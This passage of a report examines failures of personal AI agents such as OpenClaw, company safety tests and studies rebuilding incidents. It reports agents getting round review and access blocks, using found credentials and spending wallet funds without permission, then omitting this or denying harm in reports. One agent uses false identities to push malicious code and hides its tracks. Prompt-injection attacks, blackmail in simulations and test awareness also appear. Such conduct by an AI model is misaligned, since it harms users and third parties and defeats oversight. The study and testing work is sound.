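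The 521 weaknesses can't be read as a count of attacks, because Akhond and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could exploit them, and one report can contribute several. A single Reddit post about exposed control panels counts as five. Some reports involve no attacker, such as one about an agent that got stuck in a loop and used about two million tokens in six hours. Others are warnings about what a malicious email could do. One post claims that a skill had stolen developers' keys, but the researchers didn't verify it.

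The sample also can't show how common these problems are. The 162 posts are about 0.6% of the total, but that only measures what people discuss on Reddit. The filter may have missed some relevant posts too. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant, but with a sample that small, up to 1.5% of the roughly 24,000 rejected posts could still be relevant. That would be about 360 posts, more than twice as many as the study kept. The researchers accept that their counts are minimums.

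The comments contained 543 practical suggestions. The most common, at 27%, was to give the agent less access.

### Telling a hijack from a mistake

Four checks help to determine whether a hacker or the model caused an incident. An operator may be tempted to blame a hacker, and a careless reader of the transcript may blame the model.

| What to check | Points to a hijack | Points to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
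| Source of the instruction | The goal first appears in an email, web page or file | The action grew out of the operator's own request |
| Installed skills | A skill calls for the action or contacts a server its documentation doesn't mention | No skill has anything to do with it |
| Credentials used | An unknown device logged in, or an account was active without a matching tool call | Every action matches a tool call on the operator's machine |
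| Timing | The trouble began just after the agent read outside text or loaded a new skill | It began partway through a normal task |

The source of the instruction is the best evidence of what caused an incident. Suppose an agent has emailed a tax return to an address the operator doesn't know. The operator can search the transcript for the first appearance of that address. If it is in a newsletter the agent read a minute earlier, the cause is almost certainly prompt injection. If the operator had asked the agent to send the return to an accountant and the agent picked the wrong contact, the cause is the agent's own mistake. The search should include the memory files, where an instruction may have been stored for weeks.

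An attacker who got in through the Gateway could write to the agent as the operator, so an instruction under the operator's name needs a second check. The attacker's messages wouldn't normally appear in the operator's own chat app.

Uninstalling a suspicious skill may not remove everything it set up. Unit 42 found skills whose scheduled jobs kept running after the skills were uninstalled. The list of scheduled jobs and a record of the computer's outgoing connections are therefore worth saving before anyone cleans up.

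Credential use can reveal an attack that didn't involve the agent, such as a thief making calls with a copied key. The operator should first rule out that the calls came from a separate program the agent wrote, like the ones that ran up dev112's bill.

Timing is the weakest of the four because agents also act on a schedule, so activity at three in the morning may only be a scheduled heartbeat.

One Reddit user in the study by Akhond and colleagues had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The researchers classed this as an access problem, which is compatible with either explanation. The user hadn't mentioned connecting Instagram, so an investigation should start by finding out whose login sent those messages, but logs are often missing. The study also describes a GitHub issue in which poor logging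 made prompt injection harder to detect until the developers improved the logging.

### Whether beginners should run OpenClaw

One of OpenClaw's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned on Discord that if you can't use a command line, it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". Cruz reports that Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, wrote that "Most non-techies should not install this".

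In August 2026, the project released OpenClaw 2.0, which was faster and simpler to set up. The news site The Register objected that security hadn't kept up, since the software still stored passwords unencrypted and didn't turn on its sandbox automatically. The objection is fair, because the difficult installation had kept some beginners out, and making it easier without safer defaults exposes the people the maintainers had warned.

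The maintainers are right that someone who can't use a command line would struggle to carry out the checks above, but knowing how to use one is poor protection against these attacks. ClawJacked threatened professional developers, and on Macs the ClawHavoc skills included instructions to paste a command into a terminal, which an experienced user may do without thinking.

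## What AI companies test before release and which failures those tests miss

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how the company tested the model and what it found. Many of these tests now run the model as an agent, so their results can be compared with what happened to private users.

OpenAI's newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. The detailed scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are therefore still a fair guide to the new models. That card also includes results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the file deletions of July 2026.

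### What the tests measure

The broadest test put models into simulated workplace software for email, messaging, web browsing and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, meaning written instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval.

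| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

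OpenAI's own products include the policy by default. An OpenClaw agent that calls the same model gets OpenClaw's instruction files instead, so the columns without the policy are probably more relevant to its operator. With GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the policy made unauthorised transactions five times as common.

The zeros for destructive action are compatible with GPT-5.6's deletion of home folders. Those deletions mostly came from the mix-up over HOME, and a model has little opportunity to make that mistake in an exercise that uses email and sales software.

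Two other tests measured whether models respect limits. In one, each task began just after Auto-review, the Codex feature that rejects high-risk actions, had rejected one of the agent's actions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In the other, the agent ran into an obstacle in its environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the stakes in this test were mostly low and that its other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. Still, this test is the closest to the PocketOS case, in which an agent deleted the customer database after its login details didn't work.

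OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the prompt injection attacks in its internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This test is closer to what a personal agent faces, because a stranger who has its email address can keep trying. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

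Results on tests of honest reporting have improved a great deal. OpenAI gave models questions that required a web search while the search tool was unavailable. In the updated version of this test, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention the problem in its final answer 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Astra. For Anthropic's models, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites rates of dishonest summaries of coding work of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But progress isn't steady. According to Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

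OpenAI does not report results for coercion separately. The best-known test of coercion is a simulation that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which models from several companies blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down. The simulation differs from the agent MJ Rathbun's attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, because nobody was threatening to replace MJ Rathbun.

### A replay of employees' tasks

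OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary coding work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' replies and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor then graded the result from 0 to 4.

Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at this level (0.063%), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a level 4 flag, which marks actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

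In one of the 34 cases, an employee asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Dev112's Codex session did something similar when it found paid API keys in the project folder and used them. Searching for credentials was one of the few kinds of lower-level flag that became more common with Astra.

As an illustration, at a rate of one task in 1,600, someone who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would see four or five of these cases a year. OpenAI warns that the results reflect its internal use better than public use, because the tasks differ. The replay also covers only one turn of each conversation, so it can't show mistakes that build up over a long run.

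Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so test recognition probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. In tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

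### Test conditions and incident conditions

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added results for dots, its own always-on agents. A dot has a cloud computer and a browser, does recurring work, and contacts its user by text message, email or Slack. Dots are the closest thing to OpenClaw in these cards, though they aren't personally run agents, because OpenAI runs them on its own machines.

| Condition | In the incidents | In OpenAI's published tests | Covered? |
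|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Hours to weeks | Up to 12 tasks in a row, and simulated deadlines of up to a year | Partly |
| Compaction | Probably removed Yue's approval rule | No check of whether a rule survives it | No |
| Outside instructions | SOUL.md, skills, files the agent edited | Permissive prompts written by testers, and runs without the confirmation policy | Partly |
| Real accounts | Email, AWS, iMessage, a gym's booking system | Imitation accounts and simulated tools | No |
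| Several models in one agent | Rathbun's operator switched models, and a safety classifier switched Guillemot's session | Each model separately | No |
| Third parties | A maintainer, a gym customer, strangers with email addresses | Simulated outsiders and software maintainers | Partly |
| Stop channel | Yue's messages didn't stop the run | Permission withdrawn during a task, with no check of the channel itself | Partly |
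| Absent operator | Overnight runs, and an operator who wrote "dont ask me" | Automated replies in place of a person | Partly |

The longest test of dots gave them chains of seven or twelve related tasks in which what they were allowed to do often changed without anyone saying so. There were no severe violations, but moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of the seven-task chains and 19.7% of the twelve-task chains. If every task carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve tasks would have been only about 14%. The risk per task may therefore grow as the history gets longer, although the difference could be due to chance. An OpenClaw agent can easily do more than twelve tasks in a day.

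The simulated deadlines are less informative about long runs. OpenAI gave Astra deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year, along with a clock and a way to wait. The rate at which Astra worked around warnings fell only slightly, from 17.2% at four minutes to 15.0% at a year, and OpenAI suspects the fall reflects less engagement with the task. But a model given a year can still finish quickly, so a long deadline doesn't fill the context window the way a month of email does.

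One test resembles Yue's attempts to stop her agent. OpenAI changed the situation partway through 49 tasks, and in 17 of them it explicitly changed what the dot was permitted to do. The dot adapted correctly all 17 times, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level. The test also measures only how the model responds to a change once it receives it. Yue's messages may not have reached the model in time, and this test would not detect that kind of failure.

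OpenAI came close to testing for lost instructions as well. To measure prompt injection, it sent 500 emails to each of 100 dots, 166 of them malicious, and none of the attacks succeeded. An inbox of this size may well have triggered compaction, but OpenAI did not score whether the dots still followed a rule from before the emails arrived.

The separate scores also don't measure what happens when one model takes over from another partway through a job, as when Guillemot's session moved from Fable to Opus 4.8. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic rated the behaviour of Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Even if that rating is accurate, either model could still do badly with a half-finished script that the other had designed.

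The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the test that best represents an agent that can affect third parties while its operator is away. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the whole environment. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra sometimes attacked an open-source project outside the exercise. It first made useful contributions to earn the developers' trust, used invented identities to deceive them, and wrote malicious code for the project. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising that they were automated.

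### Three kinds of gap

These results don't measure some of the behaviour in the incidents, such as how often a model forgets an approval rule after compaction or publishes an attack on a named person after a rejection. Good results on other tests are weak evidence about these behaviours.

A model that does well on one safety test may do badly on a similar one. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added an easier target that the model wasn't supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unsanctioned action more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests measure whether a model that is stuck on its task will go after a forbidden target, but they rank the two models in opposite order. OpenAI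 cautions that the absence of attacks in its test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

For other incidents, a relevant test exists but its conditions are milder. In AISI's exercise, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI reworded them to rule out internet access more explicitly. Private operators often write vaguer instructions, like Luo's request to join Moltbook "and other platforms", so a test with carefully worded limits can make a model look far safer than it will be when they use it.

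The prompt injection results for dots have a similar weakness. Human testers found some problems, and OpenAI rewrote its confirmation policy in response. It judged the remaining attacks acceptable partly because they usually needed an elaborate setup and either advanced techniques or "highly permissive prompts". Many people who run OpenClaw deliberately give it such prompts because they want an agent that doesn't keep asking for permission.

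Companies also release models with known failures that they consider rare or mild enough. OpenAI launched Astra knowing that it made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the workplace tasks, which were much harder than normal use. In the replay of employees' tasks, 0.063% received serious flags, which would mean about 630 flags a day if people gave the model a million comparable tasks daily. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 card that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are "transgressive". Such an incident can surprise the operator even when it is consistent with the system card.

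Outsiders sometimes can't tell which gap an incident belongs to. OpenAI's statement about the GPT-5.6 deletions leaves open whether its tests missed the HOME mistake, or found it and the company thought it rare enough to accept. To prevent a repeat, a company can write a missing test or make a mild one harder, but if it already knew the failure rate, the useful response is to limit what one failure can destroy.

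### Failures outside the model

Several incidents had causes that no test of a model alone could have found:

- OpenClaw's stop phrases didn't include the ones Yue typed.
- An agent's own iMessage replies could come back to it as new messages, which may be what happened to Chris Boyd.
- The ClawJacked flaw let a web page guess the Gateway's password.
- The DN42 agent's operator gave it full access to an AWS account.
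- dev112's OpenAI account topped itself up from a card.

Even a perfect model would have left all five weaknesses in place, but it could have reduced the harm from some of them. When an order to stop is slow to reach the agent, an agent that moves ten emails to the Trash and then checks for new messages does less damage than one that moves 200 in a single command. Similarly, a model with full access to AWS doesn't have to rent five large servers. The model's behavior can therefore be partly at fault even when the framework or the operator created the weakness.

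OpenAI tests its own models and frameworks together. It ran Astra in both Codex and the dots framework on some of its hardest workplace tasks and found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour, 0.84% in dots and slightly more in Codex. Each framework had its own confirmation policy, and dots gave its policy higher priority. These results don't apply to OpenClaw, where the operator may have replaced the policy with a persona file. Independent researchers have tested OpenClaw.

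OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-6 Astra describes a new way for framework developers to send the model an update in the middle of a turn while keeping the work it has completed. This could help other frameworks do what OpenClaw's steer setting already does, though they would still need a separate way to cancel a running command.

### The same behaviour in company-run agents

Agents run by specialists have also pursued their tasks recklessly, so private users' inexperience can't be the whole explanation. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

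In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, created false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Like Rathbun, this agent pressured a volunteer whose approval it needed, but it also used deception and had a much more dangerous aim.

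AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' hacking filters. It had also misconfigured some instructions, which made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules. But in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to finish within the rules.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two different readings. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises the role of the people who set up the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that AI companies have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent such behaviour "and they still can't do it". Mitchell's objection is a good one for the hacking exercises, because when a model told to break into one computer breaks into another, that isn't strong evidence of what it would do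 with somebody's inbox.

A less dramatic case at OpenAI is better evidence because the task was ordinary programming. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal research model had to get a trading app running on a test version of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It needed test tokens to pay the fees and couldn't get any for free. The model wrote a script that checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and spent them. According to its logs, it considered whether this was allowed and decided that it was, because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report.

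The tokens were worth almost nothing, but the agent acted much like the Codex session that used dev112's keys. It needed to pay for something, found a credential it could use and treated access as permission. dev112 had a bill that could have shown the use of the keys, whereas OpenAI discovered this incident, which happened on 26 June, on 25 September during an audit of earlier runs.

In the other well-known cases, the agents reached the outside world in different ways. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment before breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, while Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored", he said. The agents in most of the private incidents weren't being monitored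 either, and private users have far fewer people available to watch than a company does.

### What the companies say and have changed

Asked about the AISI incident, an OpenAI spokesperson said the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic's spokesperson called for stronger, shared standards for building and securing test environments. Both replies are reasonable within their scope, though OpenAI's doesn't cover the wallet case. AISI said it would restrict internet access in its hacking exercises, monitor them live, and check that each can be solved in the intended way.

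OpenAI paused a large training run over the summer while it introduced new safety and security requirements, and says it restarted the run on 28 August. In September it also began publishing reports on its models' misbehaviour, releasing six of them with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By mid-October, Grigera Naón counted 19 incidents on the public list. In the unusually frank wallet report, OpenAI concedes that a model may act on its own estimate of the harm without the owner's permission. But the scheme is voluntary and covers what OpenAI has observed, so it can't replace reports from private users.

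Anthropic's newest card covers Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its contents, including impossible tasks and a model's tendency to publish harmful code in public package registries. Both match problems from the summer's incidents. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" with the previous version, and kept it at "low" for this one.

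Monitoring is the change most likely to affect private users. OpenAI now checks all use of Astra with tools, including use by outside customers, for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the system looks for destructive changes nobody requested and can pause or end the activity. The monitoring should cover OpenClaw agents that use Astra through OpenAI's servers, but not the same agents after their operator switches to another company's model.

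OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than that of earlier models to reveal misbehaviour, which makes it harder to monitor. Mowshowitz expects monitoring of written reasoning to lose its value where it matters most. This is a smaller problem for deleted files and unwanted payments, since OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually visible in the commands themselves. Honest mistakes are harder to detect, because a command aimed at the wrong folder can look exactly like a harmless one.

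## How to turn an incident into a test, and what such tests have found

The AI companies' published tests leave out several conditions from the incidents, such as compaction and a slow channel for stopping the agent. Researchers and even private operators can write the missing tests. For example, measuring how often an agent deletes email with and without compaction can show whether Summer Yue's explanation is plausible, though it can't prove what happened in her inbox.

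### From a report to a test

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published procedure. It treats an incident report as a claim that a particular hazard in the agent's surroundings caused the agent to do harm during its task. In the report on the Replit deletion of July 2025, for example, the claimed hazard was a database used for both development and the live site. Testing such a claim takes six steps.

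1. State the failure so precisely that a program could detect it. "The agent went rogue" is too vague, but a program can count the rows missing from a database. It also matters whether anyone was really harmed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates harm to a real party from a failure that researchers only demonstrated.
2. Rebuild the agent's access and instructions, including its tools, permissions and standing files. Where the report has gaps, use neutral defaults and write down that they are guesses. An invented rule or deadline could change the decision under test.
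3. Reproduce the trigger through ordinary work. In the Replit rebuild, the agent fixes a broken search function and may run the project's tests to check the fix. Running them wipes 1,206 live records.
4. Measure the harm from the state of the system, not from the agent's report. When Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in these rebuilds, its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 sessions.
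5. Change one condition at a time. The Replit rebuild has a matched control, a copy in which the project's tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same.
6. Repeat both versions, because a model can make a different choice each time.

The hazard's effect is then a simple difference:

effect = (share of runs with harm when the hazard is present) − (share of runs with harm when it is absent)

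In the test that recreated the Replit incident, current models deleted the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

Before paying for real runs, the tester should check that an agent can fail the test. Wang, Alam and colleagues do this by running a scripted agent that behaves recklessly. It must cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control.

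A developer who only needs to know whether a software fix works can replay a recorded incident. *Chronicle* (2026) describes doing this with the model's original outputs and one added check, such as whether the deletion tool now rejects the command. A full replay needs no model calls, so the developer can repeat it after every update. But because the model's outputs are fixed, the replay tests only the safeguard, not what a model would do.

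### The emptied inbox as a test

In Yue's case, the failure was that OpenClaw removed emails from the inbox before she had approved anything. To recreate it, a tester needs a throwaway account full of invented emails, a version of OpenClaw from mid-February 2026, tools for reading and trashing email, and an instruction to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The tester has to guess which model to use, since the incident database doesn't name one. The inbox must be large enough to trigger compaction. To measure the result, the tester compares the mail server's own list of what is in the inbox, the archive and the Trash before and after the run.

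| What changes | What stays the same | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| 40 emails or 400 | Rule given once in the chat | Emails moved without approval |
| Compaction at 180,000 tokens or not at all | 400 emails, same model, rule given once in the chat | Emails moved without approval |
| Rule given once in the chat or kept in AGENTS.md | 400 emails, compaction on | Emails moved without approval |
| Rule in AGENTS.md alone or with an approval gate | 400 emails, compaction on | Emails moved, and attempts the gate blocked |
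| Ordinary stop message, recognised stop phrase or ended process | A deletion run already under way | Emails moved after the stop |

A large inbox triggers compaction, but it also makes the run longer and gives the agent more junk to delete, so comparing it with a small inbox doesn't isolate the effect of compaction. The comparison in the second row does this better because the emails are identical, but it requires a model with a context window big enough to hold all of them.

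The tester should count blocked attempts to delete as well as completed deletions. Otherwise an agent that waits for approval looks the same as one that tries to delete everything and is blocked.

Testing the stop channel requires accurate times for the stop and each email moved. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends trying a stop at different moments, including while the model is writing, an approval request is open or a tool is running. Some of these tests need thirty repetitions because the result can depend on split-second timing. In the framework it describes, interrupting a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in all three attempts, so a test that checked only the message would have wrongly passed.

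Ending the process should work whatever the model does. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to halt mid-task. Two older OpenAI models never stopped in 40 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. When the software ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped.

### What rebuilt inboxes have shown

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran part of this test in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent Yue's task with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and compaction began at 100,000 tokens. After compaction, they used a scripted message such as "continue" to tell the agent to carry on, without approving any deletion.

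The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%).

The comparison before and after compaction is confounded, because by then the agent had also read more email and received a message to continue. In a better comparison, the researchers kept the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the rule in the message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The lost rule therefore explains much of the problem, but not all of it. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, which could mislead an agent even after the rule is repeated. The 100 sessions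 came from 20 random starting points with five continuation messages each, so they probably provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of the rule more carefully, using nine short office tasks with rules such as "email nobody outside the company". None of the seven models broke a rule while it was visible. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, but in none when the software protected the rule from compaction. Chen also edited one summary by hand, and GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary included it.

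Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries, but in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. An operator who changes only the model that writes the summaries should therefore repeat the test. The tasks were much shorter than a month of email, and Chen deliberately made compaction aggressive, so these rates may be too high for normal use.

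Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave newer models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet scores barely changed with more frequent compaction for the two models with million-token context windows. The agents could reread their work from disk, but the rules were only in the conversation.

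Wang, Alam and colleagues built their own version of the inbox, and GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted nothing improperly in 30 sessions. This could mean that newer, stronger models no longer make the mistake, or that the rebuild left out something important, such as the stray instruction to be proactive that Yue thought she might have missed. Thirty sessions is also a small sample.

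### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a failure | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
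| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

If an agent has no failures in 300 runs, its true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. Even a far lower rate matters when many people use the same agent. If 100,000 people run a task every day and it fails once in 100,000 runs, an average of one person a day will have a failure. A test of 300 runs would miss a problem this rare 99.7% of the time.

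Ruling out such a rate would take about 300,000 runs. If each run reads 200,000 tokens of email once, at $5 per million tokens, the test costs at least $300,000. Few private operators could pay for that, so they need to limit what a rare failure can destroy.

Comparing two conditions takes fewer runs if the difference is large. With 30 runs of each version, five failures in one and none in the other would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03 in a one-sided exact test), but four against none would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. A few dozen runs can therefore reveal a large effect of compaction, though they are too few to show that an agent is safe.

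The formula also holds only if the runs resemble the situations the tester cares about. Three hundred runs on the same inbox measure the failure rate for that inbox only. It is better to vary the emails and the wording of the request while keeping each pair of versions matched.

### A hundred rebuilt incidents

To apply their procedure on a large scale, Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 reports and had AI agents build 108 tests from 96 of the incidents. They then ran five models three times in each condition: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol. Depending on the model, the agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it.

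The five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 tests (53%). Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23. In 16 more, the harm occurred only after the researchers changed the test, for instance by allowing more steps or adding a product detail that the incident report had left out. The researchers include all three groups when they say they reproduced the harm in 89% of the tests. They never reproduced it in the remaining 12, but this doesn't show that those reports are false, because most reports leave out the conversation before the harmful step.

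Differences between tests explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in all 30 runs of a test where a cleanup script could reach the home folder, and in all 30 runs of another where a deletion could follow links into other folders. Matt Shumer and Craig lost their files through the same kinds of mistake. In 60 runs of a test that recreated Lobstar Wilde's oversized cryptocurrency payment, the same model never made that mistake.

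To test what would have prevented the harm, the researchers also took the tests that each model failed most often and added a note to the output of every tool. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions. To check whether any interruption would help by making the model look again, they tried a note of the same length about something else. With that note, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98% across the models.

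Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better, with harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 tests it could complete. On the same tests, the other five models had harm rates of 15% to 35%. But Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in another 30 tests, so the comparison leaves out a large part of the set.

Most of these sessions used the researchers' own simple agent loop, which may not behave like a finished product, so the researchers also ran ten of the deletion tests in Codex and Claude Code with nobody approving actions. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always in the same test, where the agent copied placeholder files whose real contents were in Apple's iCloud and then deleted the originals. The researchers' loop gave almost the same results with the same models.

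### Six agents and twenty researchers

Rebuilding a known incident can't reveal a failure that nobody has reported yet. Shapira and colleagues looked for new failures in *Agents of Chaos*, their February 2026 experiment. They ran six OpenClaw agents day and night on separate virtual machines. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to trick, pressure or overload the agents. The paper describes eleven case studies and some attacks that failed.

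The secret that led Ash to reset its email client was a fictional password from a researcher who didn't own the agent. She asked Ash to delete it after Ash accidentally revealed that it existed. Before the reset, Ash asked her for confirmation, but not the owner, whose email it was about to disable. Ash then claimed that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The owner had to set up the agent's email again by hand.

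In other cases, agents also reported success too early or started work that had no end. One agent kept answering the same emails, and fixing it took several days. In a test, a researcher asked the agent Ash to keep checking a file that each check would change. Ash started two background programs that would have run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" In another test, two agents told to answer each other's messages continued for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves.

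Flux once mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes. An agent reacting to its own messages may also have caused Chris Boyd's flood of iMessages.

Some agents protected information only when the request sounded suspicious. Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the stranger asked for it. Ash recognised an impostor who had copied its owner's display name in an existing channel. When the impostor opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory and instruction files on request. The two attempts on Ash are close to a matched comparison, since the impostor used the same name and the main difference was whether Ash could see the earlier conversation. A tester could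 make this a proper matched comparison by repeating both versions thirty times.

The experiment did not measure failure rates, because one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Its results can't be used to rank the two models, because the Kimi and Claude agents had different owners and worked on different Discord servers. The setup departed from OpenClaw's security advice, and the agents could run any command, some with administrator rights. The results apply most directly to operators who ignore that advice, for example by adding an agent to a group chat.

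### Three studies that measured rates

Three other studies did measure how often OpenClaw agents fail. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined complete records of what the agent did (Clawdbot is one of OpenClaw's earlier names). *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with malicious text hidden in material they had to read for their work. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested them with false information or harmful skills planted in the files an agent keeps between sessions.

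| Study | Models | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | MiniMax M2.1 | 34 | Safe in about 59% of cases |
| Wei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-5.1 | 120, three runs each | Attacks succeeded in 40% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |
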